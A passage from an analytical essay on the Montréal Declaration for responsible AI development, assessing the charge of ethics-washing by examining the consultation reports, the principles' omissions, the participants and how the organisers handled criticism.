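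The guideline is based on the OECD's principles and never names the Declaration. This may be because industry participants in the 2024 discussion wanted the AMF to align local initiatives with existing frameworks and harmonise Canadian rules with international ones, as the AMF's *AI in the financial sector* page reports. The OECD's principles suited that purpose better, since Canada and the organisation's other members had endorsed them in 2019. Some indirect influence on the guideline is plausible, because the same page begins its history of the AMF's work on AI with the signing of the Declaration. However, the documents establish the Declaration's influence only on the voluntary practices of 2024.

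## The charge of ethics-washing

Ethics-washing means using talk of ethics to gain a good reputation or prevent regulation without changing conduct. It is a more serious charge than ineffectiveness. A hospital that signs the Declaration, tries to follow it and fails has signed an ineffective text. It is guilty of ethics-washing only if signing also brought it a benefit its conduct had not earned, such as public trust or lighter regulation.

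A charge of ethics-washing can be about motive or function. The charge about motive is that people promote ethical principles to avoid legal regulation. It requires signs of that intention, such as internal correspondence or lobbying against a bill. The charge about function is that ethics talk calms criticism, even if the drafters are entirely sincere. It requires evidence that objections grew weaker as they went through the process, and preferably that critics or legislators demanded less afterwards.

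Criticism of corporate ethics codes doesn't necessarily apply to a university's text, and criticism of the Declaration itself is scarce. By 2024 scholars had published about six articles on it, five in the humanities and social sciences and one in computer science. None was by a legal scholar, although the drafters hoped the Declaration would lead to laws. The best source for testing the charge is the organisers' own consultation report. They had an interest in presenting themselves well, but they included much that critics can use.

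### Whether the aim was to avert regulation

All the workshop tables agreed on three priorities for making AI development responsible: legal provisions (listed first), training for everyone, and independent bodies to oversee AI. *Démarche et méthodologie*, the first part of the consultation report, adds that in some fields the recommendations must lead to changes in the law (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018). Organisers who wanted to avert regulation could have left this out.

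*Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus* (Gibert, 2018) summarises written submissions from organisations and individuals, which support the same conclusion. Quebec's privacy regulator, which later signed the Declaration, and a group called MAIEM both held that self-regulation could not be enough and wanted companies to be audited. The regulator preferred a preventive approach to one based on penalties. Gibert, himself one of the drafters, went further than the regulator and wondered whether the power of the digital multinationals would also call for tougher, more coercive measures.

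The drafters had an interest in the success of AI. One ran Facebook's Montréal laboratory, and Dilhac and Abrassart proudly describe the city as a centre of fast-growing AI companies. In his article for The Conversation, Bengio wanted stronger laws that would protect patients' data but also allow it to be pooled so that AI could heal more people. Such a law would suit AI researchers well. But wanting a favourable law is different from wanting no law, and Bengio and Dilhac both publicly called for legislation.

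Senneville Robert's master's thesis compares the AI communities of Montréal and Toronto, using twelve interviews and a review of newspapers. It attributes Montréal's stronger attachment to "ethical and responsible" AI to structural conditions, an explanation that does not depend on bad faith.

Neither the organisers' consultation report nor their public statements suggest a plan to head off a law. Signatories may have had their own motives, which would have to be examined case by case. Levio used its signature as publicity, which is consistent with ethics-washing, but a firm that really had changed its practices would probably advertise its signature too.

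### What the principles leave out

Principles can reassure people while requiring little of anyone if they omit what people worry about most. Legal critics of the Declaration argue that it treats AI as separate from the people and institutions around it, and the harms of AI as future harms.

The complaint about separation has some merit. The Montréal Declaration's preamble contrasts "autonomous systems" with "natural intelligence" and does not mention the people who collect and label data or the offices that act on the results. The clauses are better, since the equity principle requires acceptable working conditions at every stage of an AI system's life, from the extraction of raw materials to recycling, and explicitly includes data processing. But the drafters wrote little about how an agency, its staff and its software produce a decision together. Requiring a human to make the final decision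 does not help much if that person always accepts the software's recommendation.

The complaint about the future is also partly right. Between February and May 2018 the workshops discussed 18 scenarios, all set in Quebec in 2025. In one, Sylvia hacks her former partner's smart fridge so that it no longer accounts for his peanut allergy, and he ends up in hospital. An algorithm gives her an 80% chance of reoffending, and a judge must choose between its recommendation of prison and a new rehabilitation programme, which the algorithm can't allow for because it has no data on it. The scenario illustrates well what goes wrong when software learns only from the past, but it has little in common with the experience of people whom policing or welfare software had already harmed by 2018.

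Dilhac and Abrassart, two of the organisers, trace decision algorithms in health care to the 1950s and note that these already raised the question of who is responsible for an error. The Montréal Declaration's glossary warns that training data can reinforce old ways of organising society that people now contest. Its example is software that improves traffic flow when changing the transport system might be better. But none of the 62 clauses names an existing system or a group harmed by one.

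A harsher objection is the mistaken claim that the equity principle opposes domination based on power, wealth or knowledge but leaves hierarchies of race and gender acceptable. The clause immediately before the one on domination forbids AI systems to "create, reinforce, or reproduce discrimination" based on social, sexual, ethnic, cultural or religious differences, among others. The word "reproduce" presupposes that discrimination already exists.

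The draft's principle of justice, which Gibert reproduces, listed age and mental and physical abilities among the grounds of discrimination to be eliminated. The final clause omits both. The words "among other things" presumably cover them, but a disabled person now has to infer a protection that the draft stated explicitly.

#### "All sentient beings"

Some legal critics argue that the well-being principle's reference to "all sentient beings" could be used to divide people into the sentient and the non-sentient. They connect the wording with transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, and with ideas they consider close to eugenics.

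The evidence favours a simpler reading, that the drafters wanted to include animals. In French, Dilhac and Abrassart write of "êtres sensibles", beings that can feel, which covers animals without excluding any people. One of the solidarity clauses mentions "non-human animals". The online questionnaire included questions on whether an autonomous weapon may kill an animal and whether an AI may run an abattoir, and large majorities answered no to both. Gibert noticed that none of the submissions challenged the principle's broad scope, and thought this might reflect changing attitudes to animals. According to Books & Ideas' *Martin Gibert*, he also co-edits a journal opposed to speciesism, the view that belonging to the human species gives a being greater moral importance.

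Respondents to the consultation questionnaire gave hesitant and contradictory answers when asked whether people should develop AI that can feel well-being. Some submissions apparently accepted that a machine able to suffer would deserve moral consideration. Gibert called the point very speculative, because AI systems were very far from having sensations or emotions.

The objection is stronger against another clause of the same principle, which allows AI to cause "ill-being" if this makes a "superior well-being" possible. The drafters did not specify whose well-being counts or who weighs it against the harm. An employer could defend software that makes its staff miserable by arguing that it makes a larger number of customers happy. The principles on autonomy and privacy would rule out some of these trade-offs, but the clause itself sets no limit. The drafters kept the growth of well-being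 as the goal, although MAIEM had suggested aiming to reduce suffering instead, which would have made such trade-offs harder to defend.

### Who took part, and the claim to democratic legitimacy

Dilhac and Abrassart claim that the recommendations from the consultation have strong democratic legitimacy. This claim matters to the charge that the declaration functions as ethics-washing, because a text that seems to come from the public is harder to criticise than one that comes from 18 experts.

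The public record mostly does show who took part, contrary to one objection. Dilhac and Abrassart list about 220 participants who agreed to be named, seven of whom were also drafters, and they name the experts they consulted. The complete report, *Rapport de la Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable* (2018), has separate parts on the winter workshops, the autumn activities and the online responses.

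The record is weaker on who took part. Dilhac and Abrassart considered diversity of social background, gender, generation and ethnic origin necessary for good deliberation. Yet the participant profile they published covers only sex, age, education and sector of work, so readers cannot tell how many participants belonged to an ethnic minority and can judge social background only from education and sector of work. Men and women took part in nearly equal numbers, and a large majority of participants had post-secondary education.

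Recruitment probably favoured people who were already interested. The organisers sought people who worked with AI through university faculties and research centres, and members of the public through social media, partners' websites and, above all, local libraries. Only 83 people answered the online questionnaire, and several of them had advanced knowledge of AI.

Some events did reach a wider range of people. In April 2018, secondary-school students and retired people from Montréal's Saint-Michel district met at the Maison d'Haïti to discuss a scenario about a smart fridge. They talked about cooking as a way of showing affection, which no other group discussing that scenario had raised. In October, about 50 elected officials and employees from several unions met to discuss how AI was transforming work, according to the Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)*. The organisers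 deserve credit for these meetings, though a smart fridge is a less contentious subject than predictive policing, which was also a workshop theme.

The make-up of the drafting team is also contentious. Besides computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers, it included specialists in public health, design and library science, and a vice-dean of social science. The credits list nobody under race studies, disability studies, media studies or science and technology studies, though job titles are only a rough guide to what people know. A specialist in disability might have noticed that the clause on discrimination no longer mentioned disability.

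The public did influence the principles. The workshops led the organisers to separate diversity from equity and to add prudence and environmental sustainability. Participants also wanted people to be able to understand algorithmic decisions and act on them, which the final text covers under democratic participation. One group, discussing self-driving cars, proposed a separate principle of security. The final text has no such principle, but its prudence principle requires AI systems to be secure.

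Experts nevertheless controlled the beginning and end of the process. A committee of nine chose the draft's seven values before the workshops began, and all nine later helped write the final text. Dilhac and Abrassart acknowledge that the Declaration does not simply record what people said in the workshops. They asked ethicists to point out which of the participants' arguments were known to be wrong or biased, and expert committees turned the proposals into recommendations.

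The participants were volunteers, neither elected nor selected to be representative of Quebec. The consultation gives the Declaration a better claim to reflect public concerns than a code a company writes in private, but "strong" democratic legitimacy is too much to claim.

### Whether the process absorbed criticism

In *How to translate artificial intelligence?*, Roberge, Senneville and Morin (2020) make the charge of ethics-washing in terms of function. They use the sociologist Michel Callon's idea of "translation" to argue that people who put vague excitement and worry about a technology into specific language gain authority over how everyone else discusses it. They also apply the idea to the debate on "killer robots" and to Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 appearance before Congress, where he presented machine learning as the solution to Facebook's problems.

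Some critics treat the Declaration as their prime example of how interested parties set the terms of a debate "while avoiding substantive commitment". They argue that its promoters defined in advance the problems they claimed to solve, and that they acknowledged dangers mainly to show awareness of them, thereby turning criticism into a justification for carrying on.

The committee's choice of the seven values fits the first part of this account. The organisers chose which principles to discuss before asking citizens how problems might arise, although citizens did add to the list. The point about commitment is a fair criticism of the signatures, but it applies less to the text, which has more demanding clauses.

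The organisers did ask whether some AI systems should exist at all, although another complaint is that they never did. Dilhac and Abrassart discuss Melody, a chatbot that makes medical diagnoses, and question whether such a system should replace doctors even if it is more accurate. They suggest that society might do better to train more doctors. The questions about weapons and abattoirs were of the same kind. Little of this made it into the principles. The drafters reserved the decision to kill for human beings and forbade certain uses of AI, such as spreading propaganda, but they proposed no ban on any named technology, such as facial recognition.

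The best evidence for the charge is in Dilhac and Abrassart's own introduction. They report that people asked whether the Declaration was a futile academic exercise, whether setting principles for AI amounted to endorsing it, and why the organisers did not criticise it instead. Dilhac and Abrassart accept that these questions are reasonable and that distrust of technology's promoters has good historical grounds. But they ask critics to join the deliberation rather than undermine efforts to steer AI, arguing that criticism will neither stop innovation nor change its course.

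That is very close to what Roberge and colleagues describe. The organisers recorded the objection, conceded much of it and turned it into a reason to take part. The organisers' claim that criticism cannot change the course of technology was also too strong, since San Francisco and Oakland banned their police from using facial recognition in 2019.

Dilhac and Abrassart's advice on running discussions leans the same way. They warn that a group that starts out wary of AI will probably end up hostile to it, and recommend diverse groups and moderation to prevent this. One method was to introduce unexpected events into the scenarios. Their warning that groups can become more extreme is reasonable, but their only example is of hostility. Elsewhere they acknowledge that experts can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic.

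Jean-Claude Ravet, editor of the Quebec review *Relations*, argued in his submission that an ideology serving powerful multinationals was passing itself off as science, and that people should stop treating the spread of AI as inevitable. Gibert summarised the submission at some length, but noted that it was more a general view of AI than an improvement to any principle. The final preamble similarly warns against the illusion that calculation can master the future, and calls the wish to govern society by algorithm "an old pipe dream", but none of the clauses develops the warning. The text doesn't show whether the drafters listened to critics like Ravet or found a harmless place for what the critics said.

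Nobody seems to have shown that the Declaration made critics quieter or legislators less demanding. The federal government proposed a law on AI less than four years after the launch, so the Declaration did not remove regulation from the agenda. The evidence supports only a limited version of the charge about function, that the organisers took the development of AI for granted and absorbed objections to it without giving up much. There is no good evidence for the charge about motive.
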